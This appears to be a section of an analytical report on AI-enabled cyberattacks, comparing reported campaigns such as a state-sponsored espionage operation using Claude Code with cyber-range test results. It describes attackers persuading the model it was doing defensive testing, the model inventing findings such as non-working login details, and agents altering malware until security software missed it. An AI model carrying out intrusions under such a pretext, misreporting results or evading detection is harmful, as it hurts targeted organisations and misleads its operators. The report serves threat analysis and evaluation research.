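Most of what outsiders know about malicious use comes from AI companies and security firms, because attackers don't publish accounts of their operations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

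| Stage | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Chose the targets and persuaded Claude that it was doing defensive testing |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Gave general direction |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Found flaws and built and tested exploits (1–4 hours in Anthropic's example) | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack (2–10 minutes) |
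| Moving through the network | Collected login details and worked out what they opened | Approved access to especially sensitive systems |
| Stealing data | Extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value (2–6 hours) | Approved what to take (5–20 minutes) |
| Keeping records | Wrote notes that let other operators take over | Nothing |

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. If it saved the same share of the operators' time, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's formula would give five to ten times as many operations for the same human effort. But Anthropic inferred the share from the pace and pattern of requests, not by timing the operators. Claude also exaggerated and sometimes invented findings, such as login details that didn't work. The operators had to check its claims, which used up some of the time they saved.

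The campaign went better than later range tests might have suggested. No model had completed either of AISI's ranges by March 2026, yet this group had used a 2025 model to move through real networks and steal data. The operators had advantages over AISI's agents because they had built their own scaffold, could step in at the most important decisions, and needed only a few successes among 30 targets. Some of those targets may also have been easier than the ranges.

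Other attackers have since worked the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers hacking cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In most of them, AI carried out or coordinated the attack while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. In one case, criminals broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, and AI agents did nearly all the work. The attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its stronger Mythos and Fable models, which have additional safeguards.

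Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show what attackers usually do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a larger group of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% had used Claude to develop tools such as malware, but only 6.5% had used it for lateral movement, the skill that cyber ranges are largely designed to test. Many of the other users may have preferred to do that stage themselves, or may never have reached it.

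The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also found that the number of techniques an attacker used predicted risk poorly. The espionage group used 30, no more than some low-risk accounts did. It stood out because its scaffold let Claude link the stages of an attack without waiting for a person.

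### Whether attacks have risen with test scores

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public ledger, collects published reports of attacks in which the attackers used AI or probably did.

| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI did some of the work by itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

At the same pace, 2026 would end with about 201 reports, 2.5 times as many as 2025. The last column would reach about 90, seven times its 2025 figure. That is close to the roughly sixfold yearly growth in AISI's time horizons, but probably by coincidence, since the 2025 figure is small and attacks need not grow at the same rate as task lengths. Many of the other entries are frauds with faked voices or video, which hacking tests don't measure.

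The ledger's compilers warn that they count only what people noticed and wrote up. If investigators recognised AI in 10% of the attacks that used it one year and in 20% the next, reports would double even if the number of attacks stayed the same. Some attacks never come to light, and a careful attacker who runs an open-weight model on private computers leaves no record with any AI company. Clumsy attacks are easier to spot, so published cases probably make AI-assisted attackers look less skilled than they are.

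Most reports also come from organisations with an interest in the subject. *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (Palmer, 2026) reports CrowdStrike's finding that AI-enabled attacks had nearly doubled in a year, and CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks. Anthropic's accounts advertise the power of its models and the vigilance of its staff, although they also reveal that its safeguards failed for a time. Independent confirmation is rare, with only 57 of the ledger's 289 cases having two or more independent publishers.

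Government agencies have less of a commercial stake in what they report, and the NCSC's observations are useful because they changed during the year. In September, Martin wrote that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates for months but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Two months later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

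The rise followed Mythos Preview's jump in test scores by about five months, but the NCSC attributed it instead to attackers using freely available hacking scaffolds, designed for security testing, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) likewise found that research released around the Black Hat security conference in August showed attacks becoming faster and larger but still relying on known methods.

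Most of the change observed so far is what the U.S. AI Safety Institute calls automation. Tests of the best closed models are a poor guide to when attacks will rise, because attackers have to wait until they can get a similar model cheaply and someone has built a scaffold for it. The lag between closed and open-weight models is probably a better guide. Few people had access to Mythos Preview, so the absence of a surge in spring didn't show that its scores were wrong.

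Records of attacks also can't separate the model's contribution from the operator's. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, linked the growing risk to the use of AI "by sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals". Anthropic, by contrast, concluded in September that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. Its cases include individuals who ran campaigns against many victims, but nobody knows what those people could have done without AI.

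### Where tests overstate and understate ability

Tests are most likely to overstate what a model can do against defended targets. Most ranges had no defenders trying to stop the attack, and neither did the university trial of ARTEMIS. The NCSC found that the new scaffolds were noisy and easy to detect in real attacks, and that standard precautions would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. AISI concluded from its own results only that Mythos Preview could exploit systems with weak security. It plans to add ranges with active monitoring and to track how AI performs against real systems.

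This weakness may not last. The NCSC warned that future scaffolds could prioritise stealth, and one espionage group in Anthropic's September cases had already automated part of the work of avoiding detection. When security software recognised the group's malware, the group's agents altered it and tried again until it went undetected. A test that gives an agent one attempt at evasion would underestimate the ability of a group that can practise in private.

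Tests understate ability when attackers or defenders have better scaffolds than the evaluators. The UK government teams and the Chinese espionage group had opposite aims, but both got their results by dividing the work among agents and having people make the important decisions. An evaluator who runs a model alone in a simple scaffold does not measure how much either practice helps.

Budgets outside the tests can also be far larger. A run on one of AISI's ranges costs roughly one or two hundred dollars, whereas Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits. Those credits went to defenders, but a wealthy government could spend as much on attacks. If much of the spring surge in discovered flaws came from spending, as Epoch AI suspects, a test with a small budget would have missed it.

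Finally, attackers can try many targets. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, describes a hacker who set AI agents on more than 1,200 websites from late September. They breached about 100 companies for about $5,000 in tokens, or $50 per breach. The success rate was only about 8%. If an evaluator gave a model with that chance of success ten independent attempts, it would fail all ten about 42% of the time:

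(1 − 100/1,200)¹⁰ ≈ 0.42

The hacker didn't need the model to be reliable, because each attempt cost about $4 and there were always more websites to try.
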